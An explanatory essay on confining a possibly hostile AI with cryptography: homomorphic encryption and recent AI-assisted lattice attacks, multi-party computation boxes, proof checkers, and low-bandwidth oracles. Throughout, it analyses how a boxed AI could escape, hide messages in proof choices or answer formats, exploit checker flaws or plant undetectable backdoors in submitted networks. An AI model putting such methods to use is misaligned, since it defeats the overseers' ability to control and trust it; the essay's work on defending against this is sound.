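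Plain LWE is bulky because every equation needs its own list of random coefficients. A variant called Ring-LWE reuses them. It turns the single pair (10, 3) into two equations, with the coefficients (10, −3) and (3, 10). With 1,024 unknowns, one list of 1,024 numbers replaces a table of more than a million. Module-LWE is a compromise built from several such blocks. Both are much faster than plain LWE, but an attacker might be able to exploit the repeating pattern. Until recently this worry was mostly theoretical. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks ignore the pattern and treat these structured lattices like any others.

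### AI and the hardness assumptions

Nobody has proved that LWE is hard. Cryptographers believe it is hard largely because years of attacks have failed, and AI systems now contribute to such attacks.

Two prominent AI results from 2026 do not concern lattice problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams published an Anthropic model's refutation of the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses. These hypotheses held that some solvable problems, such as finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, have no method substantially faster than the known ones. LWE does not depend on them. Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number, a record among publicly known factorizations. Unlike RSA, LWE does not depend on the difficulty of factoring.

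A third result does concern lattices. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, produced with unreleased Claude models, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). One of them shows how a quantum computer could solve some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows roughly like *n* to the power log *n*, where *n* is the size of the repeating structure. This is far slower than exponential growth. Ignoring constants, doubling *n* from 1,024 to 2,048 raises the number of steps from 2^100 to 2^121, whereas exponential growth would raise it from 2^1024 to 2^2048. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), the quantum-computing theorist Scott Aaronson concluded that these structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he was still assuming that the result was correct because the paper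 was not yet out.

The attack poses no danger to encryption in use today. The standard schemes have structures of size 256, 512 or 1,024, and Ryan notes that the method helps only at far larger sizes. Researchers who had reviewed the paper told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 quantum bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a later update in which Aaronson says one cause is that the resources needed also grow exponentially with the lattice's rank, roughly the number of structured blocks in it. The practical effect may depend on whether anyone can improve this.

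Keepers may need an AI box's encryption to hold for decades, so the long-term trend in attacks matters more than how difficult they are today. The obvious way to get a safety margin is to use longer keys. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers that included several whom Anthropic had briefed, finds that scaling up the standard schemes in a certain way would add much less security against quantum computers than experts had believed. The group also thinks it reasonable to expect better versions of the attack soon.

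FHE is particularly exposed. In CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers*, Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says the attack affects the problems behind efficient FHE schemes such as BFV and CKKS, but not the one behind GSW, a very inefficient scheme that uses plain LWE. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and its other three papers increased its confidence in those lattices. It also found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme.

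A cautious designer would therefore build the box on plain LWE. The box would then run even more slowly, because packing thousands of numbers into one operation relies largely on the ring structure. Aaronson had long favoured this kind of trade. When NIST chose structured lattices in 2022, he asked people why they would not accept larger keys to get a problem less likely to have a clever solution, and he never got an answer that fully made sense to him.

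AI systems have also contributed to other lattice attacks. An Anthropic researcher worked with the Claude model Mythos Preview to improve an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme that FHE does not use. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) derives an attack on Ring-LWE that needs no quantum computer and works when the secret consists only of zeros and ones, a choice that some FHE designers make to limit noise. Smart credits ChatGPT as the author, "with a lot of prompting" from him. The argument assumes an unproved theorem from other preprints, and Smart does not claim that the attack is practical.

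Plain LWE has survived some serious challenges. In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum algorithm that, by Schneier's account, would have broken essentially all lattice-based FHE. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick separately found an error that Chen could not repair. In August 2026 Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services announced a fast quantum algorithm for a related problem, which would also have threatened FHE. Within two weeks, an update to *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reported that critical errors seemed to prevent the algorithm from working in the time claimed. Simon posted a revised draft in October, but his critics have not withdrawn their refutation.

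Ivezic (2026), in *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used*, worries that this checking process is becoming less reliable. Wu and Vidick reasoned separately, so they were unlikely to make the same mistake. Researchers who consult the same AI model may unknowingly repeat its mistakes, and several critics of Simon's paper wrote their notes with AI help. Ivezic thinks the best remedy is to have a computer check every step of a proof.

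### Could the boxed AI break its own encryption?

A superintelligence might be much better at lattice problems than any of these systems, but finding a fast way to solve LWE would not by itself let it escape. The AI works only with the readable data inside its encrypted computation. It does not see the encrypted numbers on the host and cannot alter the host's fixed sequence of operations. If LWE turned out to be easy, Christiano's proof would no longer rule out an escape, but the AI would still need a way to affect the host.

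An AI outside the box would be in a stronger position. With a fast method for solving LWE and a copy of the host's encrypted memory, it could recover the secret key and read everything in the box, including any message the boxed AI had left for an outside AI. As long as a copy survives, the keepers have to worry about every capable AI, including future ones.

### Boxes without hardness assumptions

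Lysandre Terrisse set out to build a box that does not depend on any hardness assumption. He wanted perfect secrecy, meaning that the encrypted data contains no information about the original, so even unlimited computing power would not help an attacker.

A coin toss can hide one bit perfectly. The owner flips the bit if the coin lands heads and leaves it alone if it lands tails. Someone who sees the resulting bit but not the coin learns nothing about the original, because a 0 and a 1 are equally likely whatever the original bit was. Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. On its own, it gives no way to multiply hidden bits.

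Terrisse's first post, *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, proposed a quantum version of the one-time pad. The cryptographer Min Liang had described a scheme, requiring a quantum computer, that appeared to offer perfect secrecy and run any program at most three times slower. Terrisse planned to have a computer check the security proof because he did not trust a proof on paper to hold against a superintelligence. He estimated a chance of about 95% that a superintelligence could find a flaw in the finished box, even if thousands of cryptographers agreed that it was secure.

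Terrisse found a flaw himself within four months. He showed in *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* that Liang's scheme could leak information about the program, and he offered a partial repair that works only for Clifford gates, a limited set of quantum operations. On ordinary bits, these gates can perform XOR but not AND, so they cannot run every program. He wrote to Liang about the flaw but received no confirmation.

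His July 2026 post, *A solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, turns to MPC, which needs neither a quantum computer nor a new scheme. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson discovered suitable protocols in the 1980s, as did Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently, so cryptographers have had decades to look for mistakes in them.

### Calculating with shares

MPC splits each secret number into pieces called shares. Suppose the secret is 3 and all calculations are modulo 11. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line 3 + 5*x*, whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret. Computer A receives the height at *x* = 1, which is 8. Computer B receives the height at *x* = 2, which is 13, or 2 modulo 11. Computer C receives the height at *x* = 3, which is 18, or 7 modulo 11.

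Computer A holds only the line's value at *x* = 1, which is 8. For each of the eleven possible secrets, exactly one slope produces this share, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the share reveals nothing about the secret. Any two computers together can recover the line. For example, doubling A's share and subtracting B's gives 16 − 2 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11.

A second secret, 4, lies on the line 4 + 2*x* and has the shares 6, 8 and 10. To add the secrets, each computer adds its two shares, without sending any messages. The results lie on a new line that passes through 7 at *x* = 0.

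| | A | B | C | Value at *x* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Shares of 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Sums of shares | 3 | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Products of shares | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Shares of the mask | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Products plus mask | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| New shares of the product | 4 | 7 | 10 | 1 |

Multiplication begins the same way, with each computer multiplying its two shares. The product of two lines is a parabola, and its value at *x* = 0 is three times A's result, minus three times B's, plus C's. Here that is 12 − 15 + 4 = 1. This is correct because 3 × 4 = 12, which equals 1 modulo 11.

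However, a parabola takes three points to identify, while a line takes two. If the computers multiplied these results by the shares of another secret, they would get a cubic curve, which takes four points, and there are only three computers. So they need to replace the parabola with a line that has the same value at *x* = 0, which requires them to exchange messages.

The computers first create a random number, called a mask, that none of them knows. Each computer picks a random number and splits it into shares for all three, and the mask is the sum of the three numbers. Suppose it is 5. The computers add their shares of the mask to their products and announce the results, 7, 7 and 6, from which everyone can work out that the product plus the mask is 6. This does not reveal the product, because the mask could equally have been any number from 0 to 10. The computers also hold shares of the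 same mask on a straight line, 5 + 8*x*, which are 2, 10 and 7. Each subtracts its share from 6, leaving 4, 7 and 10. These lie on the line 1 + 3*x*, so the computers have new shares of the product and can multiply again.

To run programs made of bits, Terrisse uses a number system with four elements, in which adding and multiplying 0 and 1 work like XOR and AND. The system needs at least four elements because the secret sits at position zero and each of the three computers needs a different non-zero position. The computers can run any program, since XOR and AND are enough to build one.

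They could not do this with two computers, because two points do not determine a parabola. Terrisse cites a more general theorem, which shows that no other method would avoid this limit. If two computers each hold a private bit and must compute a one-bit answer with perfect secrecy, they can compute only functions built from XOR and constants, which excludes AND. Two-computer methods for AND exist, but they again depend on hardness assumptions.

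To box an AI, the keepers split its code into shares and send one set to each computer. The computers run a public interpreter on the shares, as the host does in Christiano's protocol, and return shares of the result for the keepers to combine. The safety argument also resembles Christiano's. If computer A caught fire only when the hidden program was dangerous, the fire would reveal something about the program, but A never holds or receives any such information. The argument applies separately to B and C, and it remains valid even if someone finds a fast way to solve LWE.

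### How fast is MPC?

Terrisse tested the method on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. One of them, Conway's Game of Life, can in principle run any program. A large Game of Life pattern called Breeder 1 ran at about one step per second under MPC and three times faster without it. On a row of 256 cells, an automaton that uses only XOR ran at 133,000 steps per second, and one that also uses AND ran at about 4,000.

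A threefold slowdown is far smaller than even the best figures for FHE, but his test did not include a network. One computer held all three sets of shares in separate lists, so messages between the "computers" took almost no time. The choice of the Game of Life also favours the method, because its rules already work on single bits. An ordinary processor multiplies two 32-bit numbers in one operation, while a circuit of single-bit operations needs about a thousand ANDs. For a neural network, it would be better to share whole numbers, as in the modulo 11 example, and use bits only where the network compares numbers.

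In a real box, the computers would have to wait for each other's messages. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre, and about 0.04 seconds to cover a distance equal to the Earth's diameter. If a language model needed 1,000 rounds of messages for each word and wrote 10,000 words, the waiting would add up to 33 seconds with the computers one kilometre apart, and to about five days with them on opposite sides of the planet.

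Terrisse suggests several ways to reduce the delay. The computers can prepare the masks in advance, since the masks do not depend on the program. They can handle all the multiplications in one layer of a circuit with a single exchange of messages. Adding more computers also helps. Five points determine a curve of the fourth degree, so five computers can do two layers of multiplication before they have to return to a line.

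Neural networks also let the computers exchange fewer messages. They mostly multiply long lists of numbers in pairs and add up the results. Adding parabolas produces another parabola, so the computers can add up thousands of products first and exchange messages only once for the total.

*FHE can't save us* is much more pessimistic about MPC, estimating that it would multiply the overhead of FHE by a further factor of about 100. That estimate is for a design in which several organisations jointly run an AI that is already under FHE. Terrisse drops FHE, so the two overheads do not multiply.

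### What the three computers have to be trusted with

FHE protects the AI's code even if an intruder copies everything on the host, as long as the key is safe and LWE is hard. In Terrisse's box, an intruder who copies the shares from any two computers can read the AI's code immediately, with a subtraction like the one above. The computers' operators can do the same if they cooperate. Physical leaks could also carry shares from one computer to another, so Terrisse recommends putting the computers at least a kilometre apart.

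Using more computers makes this kind of theft harder. With five computers and random parabolas in place of lines, any two shares together reveal nothing about the secret, but three are enough to recover it. Five computers are needed because the product of two parabolas is a fourth-degree curve, which takes five points to determine. In general, this type of protocol keeps the secret as long as fewer than half the computers pool their shares.

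The computers also have to follow the protocol. Suppose that during the multiplication above, computer B announces 3 instead of 7. Any three numbers fit some parabola, so nobody notices, but the masked product becomes 21 − 9 + 6 = 18, or 7 modulo 11, instead of 6. After the computers remove the mask, the product is 2 instead of 1. B has raised the result by exactly 1 without knowing what it was. If the last step of the program produces a checker's verdict (0 for "fail", 1 for "pass"), a dishonest operator could use this trick to turn a "fail" into a "pass".

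The AI cannot make B cheat, because nothing that B receives depends on the AI. The danger comes from people, or from another AI that has broken into B. The original protocols from the 1980s include extra checks that correct false numbers as long as fewer than a third of the computers cheat. Terrisse left these checks out to keep his explanation simple. With three computers, a single cheat is already a third, so a careful builder would need at least four. The checks would also make the box slower than his test suggests.

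The messages between the computers need protection as well. The proof assumes that nobody else can read them, since an eavesdropper could collect enough shares to recover secrets. Ordinary encryption would bring back a hardness assumption. The keepers could avoid this with one-time pads, but each pad has to be as long as the messages it protects, and they would have to deliver the pads in advance. Alternatively, they could guard the cables physically, and Terrisse imagines a single, highly secured wire between each pair of sites.

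## Checking an answer before it is decrypted

Encryption or secret sharing can stop a boxed AI from affecting anything while it runs, but neither protects the person who later reads its answer. That protection depends on the checker, and Christiano regarded the checker, rather than the encryption, as the weak point of his scheme.

A person cannot do the checker's job, because checking the answer would mean reading it. In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, one reader suggested having the AI write a textbook on how to build a safe AI. Several generations of researchers would each rewrite it for the next, in the hope that the rewriting would remove any manipulation. Christiano answered that a textbook that could take over a reader's mind could also make that reader write an equally destructive one.

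### A program simple enough to verify

Another reader asked why a checker would be harder to manipulate than a person, since a superintelligence might find a bug in it and take it over. Christiano replied that Hal no longer exists when the checker starts, so it can influence the checker only through a string of bits whose length the keepers fixed in advance. Programmers can prove how a simple enough program will treat every such string, so keepers should never use a checker too complicated for them to verify.

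Ordinary testing of the checker is not enough. Suppose it wrongly accepts one string in every billion billion. A tester who tries a million random strings will almost certainly miss the error, but Hal chooses its strings deliberately. Wrongly rejecting a good answer only wastes work, but one commenter wrote that the screening must have no false positives at all, "since you have a transhuman looking for pathologically bad cases".

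Another proposal was to use several checkers. If two checkers each have a 50% chance of containing a flaw that Hal can exploit, and the flaws are independent, Hal can fool both at most 25% of the time. The figure may be lower because the same string has to fool both, and a string that takes over one program may crash the other. A sceptic replied that nobody could be confident the flaws were independent.

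### From a single "yes" to a choice of answers

The safest output to request is a yes-or-no report. In Christiano's 2010 follow-up post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, the AI looks for a proof of a mathematical statement, and a filter reports only whether the AI has supplied a valid one. The filter accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the AI cannot signal through the timing of the report.

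A "yes" is reliable even if the AI is hostile, because the filter returns "yes" only after checking a proof. A "no" could mean that no proof exists, that the AI failed to find one, or that it found one and withheld it. Christiano proposed rewards and punishments to make the AI cooperate, but later added that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

A "yes" can be valuable on its own, since it would settle a famous conjecture, although nobody would learn why the conjecture was true. (Keepers could in principle recover the proof one bit at a time by questioning many fresh copies of the AI.)

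Problems with exactly one correct answer are almost as safe. If the keepers ask for the prime factors of 2021, smaller one first, only 43 × 47 can pass the check. They can decrypt the answer knowing that Hal could choose whether to give it but not its content.

The checker has to be as strict about the format as about the mathematics. If it accepts both 43 × 47 and 47 × 43, Hal can send one bit through the order of the factors. If it ignores up to 15 blank spaces at the end, Hal can choose from 16 versions of each answer, which adds four more bits. Even if the format leaves Hal no choice, a correct answer may be harmful to know, whoever supplies it.

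Most useful questions have many correct answers, and Hal decides which one the keepers see. If they ask for a drug and 1,024 molecules meet their specification, Hal's choice among them carries ten bits. If one of those molecules has a terrible side effect that the specification does not mention, a random choice would select it about once in a thousand attempts, while a hostile Hal would select it every time. Christiano's own example was a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies and is also a destructive AI.

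### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Nobody had confined Claude, but the episode shows that a simple checker can verify even a very long proof found with an AI.

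Lean uses a large program to translate what the author wrote into elementary logical steps, and a small one, the kernel, to check those steps. Only the kernel has to be free of errors. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, one independent checker verified the whole proof in 28 minutes, using 80 processor threads. The proof had taken about six weeks to find, and no person has read all of it.

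Lean's kernel has had bugs. Programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. This puts into practice the 2010 proposal to use several checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. These two are very close to the kind of checker Christiano asked for.

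The volunteers ran their checks on an inert export, a file that contains the logical steps but no executable code, in case the original files held something malicious. An AI box would need the same precaution. The checks would also take much longer under FHE. With the slowdowns usually quoted, those 28 minutes would become 19 days at a factor of 1,000 and 53 years at a factor of 1,000,000.

A valid proof is only as useful as the statement it proves. Shortly before the announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean". Two are about the statement, namely whether it is the right one and whether the code proves exactly that statement. The other two are whether the code compiles and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

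Those questions were easy to answer in this case. The statement fits on one line, and Loeffler and Stoll had already reported a formal version of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge and Claude had no opportunity to adjust it to suit their proof. The certificate still depends on that line correctly stating Riemann's conjecture, as Diario TI's *Un matemático de Anthropic y Claude prueban la hipótesis de Riemann* points out.

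The certificate also leaves many choices open, because a prover can name intermediate results freely, put independent steps in any order and take different routes to the same theorem. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann, uno de los mayores problemas matemáticos* gives the size of the exported proof as 61,570,595,788 bytes, in 175,187 modules. One free yes-or-no choice in each module could hide a message of about 22,000 characters. One per line could hide about two million characters, roughly the length of four novels.

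Nothing suggests that this proof contains a hidden message, but the kernel would have accepted it even if it did. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* had already warned that a valid proof of the Riemann hypothesis could contain an encoded threat. Keepers could leave an AI fewer ways to hide a message by having a program rename everything in the proof and sort the steps into a standard order. The AI could still send a message through its choice of which line of argument to use.

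### Yudkowsky and Christiano on certifying an AI

Christiano designed his box for a much harder case, in which Hal's answer is itself an AI. Unlike a drug or a proof, an AI goes on making decisions after it passes the check. Hal would choose among all the programs that pass, so the check has to exclude every harmful one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, doubted that keepers would ever be in a position to use such a test. The plan makes sense only if people can build a hostile superintelligence but cannot directly build a "friendly" one, his and Christiano's term for an AI that can be relied on to act in humanity's interest. People must also be able to prove that a mind designed by the hostile AI is friendly. Yudkowsky thought this combination very unlikely.

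Yudkowsky had in mind proofs for an AI that trusted programmers would start off fairly simple. It would then modify itself perhaps a billion times, proving before each change that the change preserved what the programmers intended. A finished AI from a hostile designer has no good intentions to preserve, and Yudkowsky expected that certifying one would take considerably stronger techniques.

Christiano thought it very unlikely that people would learn to build a friendly AI before a hostile one. He also replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. People would need a formal language for defining friendliness, but would not have to find the proof themselves. Another commenter added that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

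One suggestion in the thread is to adapt Yudkowsky's techniques to the box. The checker would accept a program only if it came with a list of changes that turn a known friendly program into the new one, and a proof that each change preserves friendliness. However, the keepers would already have done the hardest part if they had a friendly program to start from, and Hal would only save them the work of improving it.

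The disagreement is over whether people could learn to recognise a safe AI before they could build one. A commenter who sided with Yudkowsky argued that anyone who understood intelligence and friendliness well enough to certify an AI could probably build a friendly one. The commenter compared this to space suits for horses, which nobody made because by the time people could reach the moon, they could also build electric rovers. Another reader objected that certifying a solution is often easier than finding it, and that people might learn to build an AI long before they had a theory of friendliness.

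So far, events have partly supported both men. As Christiano expected, companies have built very capable AI systems without a formal theory of what would make them safe. But nobody has produced the test his plan requires.

### Defining "safe"

Christiano conceded that defining friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line of Lean because mathematicians have precisely defined every term in it, but "harm" has no such definition.

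A proof about a program normally covers which outputs the program gives for which inputs. Proving that those outputs would hurt nobody also requires a formal description of people, the world and how they affect each other. Suppose the keepers define a safe AI as one whose advice causes no deaths in a mathematical model of the world, and the model leaves out a rare reaction between two common chemicals. An honest designer would probably never produce an AI that exploits the omission, but Hal would look for one. A commenter who doubted the whole approach argued that the problem is choosing the axioms rather than proving the theorems.

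Narrower properties are much easier to define. Programmers can sometimes prove that a program stops within an hour, or that it never sends more than 1,000 bits a day. But a box imposes the same kind of limits, so an AI certified this way would be boxed but not necessarily friendly. Another commenter suggested asking Hal to solve only smaller problems whose answers can be checked securely. Someone else expected such problems to be rare.

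### The argument from undecidability

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no program could do the checker's job, however well people defined harm. It starts from the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can do this correctly for every program.

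A perfect harm detector cannot exist, because it could be used to determine whether any given program stops, and no method can do that for every program. For any program *T*, we can write a new program that runs *T* in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if *T* stops, so the detector's verdict on it would reveal whether *T* stops.

The proof is correct, but it applies to a harder task than the checker's. Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if a control strategy blocks it whenever it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise. The checker only has to avoid accepting harmful programs. It can accept those that come with a valid proof of safety and reject everything else, including harmless programs that nobody has proved safe. Commenters on Christiano's post made this point in 2010, six years before the paper appeared.

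Checking a proof is different from deciding whether a statement is true. Suppose a program starts at 1, keeps adding 2 and stops if it ever reaches 100. A short proof shows that it never stops: 1 is odd, adding 2 to an odd number gives another odd number, and 100 is even. Running the program for a billion steps would not show this. To check the proof, a computer only has to confirm that each line follows from the ones before, so the check always finishes.

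Finding a proof is much harder than checking one, and Hal does this search inside the box. A commenter on Christiano's second post calculated that the time to check a proof grows in proportion to its length, while the number of candidates to search doubles with every extra bit, reaching 2^1000 for a proof of 1,000 bits.

The theorem does imply that some harmless programs will never pass the checker. If every harmless program had a proof the checker accepts, anyone could solve the halting problem by running *T* while searching for a proof of safety, because either the run or the search would eventually finish.

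Alfonseca and colleagues considered limiting the box to programs that people can verify, but thought this could not work for a superintelligence. Existing verification methods cover only highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. A superintelligence would take the state of the world as input, and its programmers would write it in a language that can express any computation.

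The point about language is weak, because a language that can express unprovable programs can also express provable ones. The keepers of an encrypted box also run every program for a fixed number of steps, so the halting problem does not arise. One of the paper's examples is also out of date. It mentions about 40 tiny programs, each with only five internal states, that researchers believed, but could not prove, would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them with a computer-checked proof.

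The stronger objection is that, in the real world, every AI clever enough to be useful may be too complicated for anyone, even Hal, to prove safe. The checker would then reject everything it received. Computability theory does not settle whether this is so.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Hal might well submit a neural network, since most AI systems today are neural networks. The keepers could then try to examine it instead of demanding a proof. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that in some cases such an examination cannot work.

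They imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a network for approving loans. The network performs well in every test, but the company holds a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. This hidden mechanism is called a backdoor.

One of their methods works on any network and uses digital signatures, which are numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The company adds a component that reads the fine details of each application as a signature and changes the decision if the signature is valid. Someone who lacks the key and can only test the network on applications cannot efficiently find even one on which it behaves differently from the original. An inspector who studies the network's weights might still notice the extra component.

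Another method defeats that inspector as well. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The altered numbers look random to anyone without the key, and detecting the change would require solving a variant of LWE, the problem behind most FHE. The hardness assumption used to confine Hal could therefore also hide a backdoor in Hal's output.

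*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this second method covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the LWE-based backdoor is weak, because someone without the key can efficiently do better than its owner.

Their own method produces much stronger backdoors in some deep networks. For any input, the backdoor's owner can find a quite different one that gives almost the same output, which nobody else can do efficiently. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell a tampered network from an untampered one. The method requires a random first layer that training leaves unchanged, and it restricts the later layers. Kalavasis and colleagues found a way to put undetectable backdoors in language models,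 but it relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique for scrambling programs that Bogdanov and colleagues describe as far from practical.

A checker that requires a proof would still be safe, because no valid proof could show that a backdoored network is clean. But the checker would probably have to reject honest networks of the same kind too. If anyone could efficiently prove that an honest network was clean, searching for such a proof would be an efficient test for backdoors, which the theorem rules out. Even a superintelligence could not get around this if the hardness assumption holds.

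The keepers might do better to control how Hal makes the network. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers and require a proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This works when the customer knows how to train the network and lacks only the computers. They consider it much harder when the customer also needs the trainer's expertise, as the keepers need Hal's.

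Sometimes people can remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and has the program compute 20 + 7, then 30 − 7, and finally the sum of the two results. Each input looks random, so all three answers are usually correct, and a majority vote over many repetitions makes an error very unlikely. The method extends to tasks that are close to certain simple mathematical functions, but nobody knows how to break up a general AI's decisions in this way.

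A more encouraging result would apply if Hal only labelled the training data and the keepers trained the network themselves. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can reconstruct any backdoor that enters a network only through its training labels. The training procedure had to learn the backdoor from labelled examples, so a defender with equally many examples can learn it the same way. But the keepers would need examples that trigger the backdoor, and a careful Hal would make those hard to find. The result also does not cover backdoors written directly into the weights, which is how Hal would plant one if it supplied a finished network.

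### Releasing only the checked answer

Even if the checker were perfect, curious keepers could still decrypt a rejected answer. They can have the host multiply every bit of the answer by the verdict, 1 for "pass" and 0 for "fail", so that a failed answer becomes all zeros. This protects them from decrypting a rejected answer by accident, but the host still holds the original in encrypted form.

Functional encryption would provide the restricted key that Christiano hoped for. The owner of a master key can issue a key that reveals only the result of one calculation on the encrypted data. For example, an email company could hold a key that reveals whether an encrypted message is spam but nothing else about it.

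For an AI box, the keepers would encrypt Hal's code, issue a key that permits only one long calculation, and then destroy the master key. The calculation would run Hal for a set time, apply the checker to the output, and return the output if it passes or a row of zeros if it fails. With the master key destroyed, nobody could read a rejected answer or look at Hal's thoughts. Christiano's argument about fires and radio signals would also apply, because any unintended effect that depended on Hal would reveal more than the permitted result.

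The restriction would also apply to the keepers. If they found a bug in the checker after destroying the master key, they could not fix it or recover a good answer it had wrongly rejected, and would have to start again with new keys. Functional encryption also would not limit Hal's choice among the answers that pass.

Functional encryption is not practical at present for anything like an AI. Cryptographers can build it from LWE for a single restricted key, which would be enough for a box, but the known method runs FHE inside it and is slower than FHE alone. Versions that allow many keys for arbitrary calculations are closely related to indistinguishability obfuscation. The schemes that run at a reasonable speed handle only simple calculations, such as weighted sums.

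Keepers willing to trust a group of people have an easier option. They can split an ordinary FHE key among several custodians, who agree to decrypt only the verdict and any answer that passes. With MPC, the computers can run the checker on their shares of the answer and release those shares only if it passes. In either case, enough custodians or operators acting together could still read a rejected answer.

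## Short and multiple-choice answers

A checker still lets the AI choose among the answers that pass. A low-bandwidth oracle has far fewer options, because it picks from a short fixed list or sends very few bits. A person can read a short list in advance, so the oracle's operators do not need a program that recognises harm.

### The list and the reward

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the oracle a list *L* of allowed answers that leaves out *e*, the output that leads to its release. The oracle would still prefer *e* but has no way to send it. In the most extreme version, the keepers ask a single question and the oracle can answer only "yes" or "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke think either answer is highly unlikely to lead to the oracle's release.

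For more general answers, the keepers estimate *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allow only shorter messages. If *K* were 20 bits, they could allow every message of 19 bits, which gives the oracle 524,288 possible answers. The oracle must also care only about the reward for its current answer, or it might split a dangerous message across several harmless ones.

The list is only half of the question, and the reward supplies the rest. Suppose the keepers want to know which of 32 companies' shares will do best next week. At the end of the week they rank the companies from 1 (best) to 32 (worst) and give the oracle the reward

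*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1),

where *o* is the company it named, *r*(*o*) is that company's rank and |*L*| is the number of companies. Naming the best company earns 31/31 = 1, the next best earns 30/31, or about 0.97, and the worst earns 0.

The keepers wanted to know which company was most likely to finish first, but an oracle that maximises its average reward under this formula names the company with the best expected rank, which may be a different one. Naming a company that is certain to finish second earns a reward of 0.97, while naming one with a 60% chance of finishing first and a 40% chance of finishing last earns only 0.6 on average.

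Some answers are hard to score even after the keepers have acted on them. If the oracle recommends a research project, the keepers have nothing to compare the result with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the recommended project and another drawn at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The keepers' judgement of "better" can be entirely subjective, because a clever enough oracle can predict what they will like.

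Announcing an answer can also change which answer is right. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, meaning the best answer is the same whether the oracle speaks or gives a blank reply. Suppose company A's shares would rise by 5% and company B's by 3% if the oracle said nothing, and that naming a company attracts buyers who add one percentage point. If the oracle names B, its shares rise by 4%, still less than A's, so A remains the best answer. If naming a company adds ten points, whichever one the oracle names comes first. The oracle then earns the full reward for either answer, and it decides the result instead of predicting it. When a question is top answer preserving, the oracle gives the same answer as a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer.

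### How much *k* answers can add to the risk

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the list contains no dangerous answer. If the keepers are not sure of that, a short list still limits the risk. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, … , *p*ₖ be the chances of a disaster after each of the *k* allowed answers. If the keepers drew an answer at random, the chance of a disaster would be the average of these numbers. A hostile AI can at worst pick the answer with the largest chance. That chance cannot exceed the sum of all *k* numbers, which is *k* times their average, so the AI can raise the risk to at most *k* times that of a random answer from the same list.

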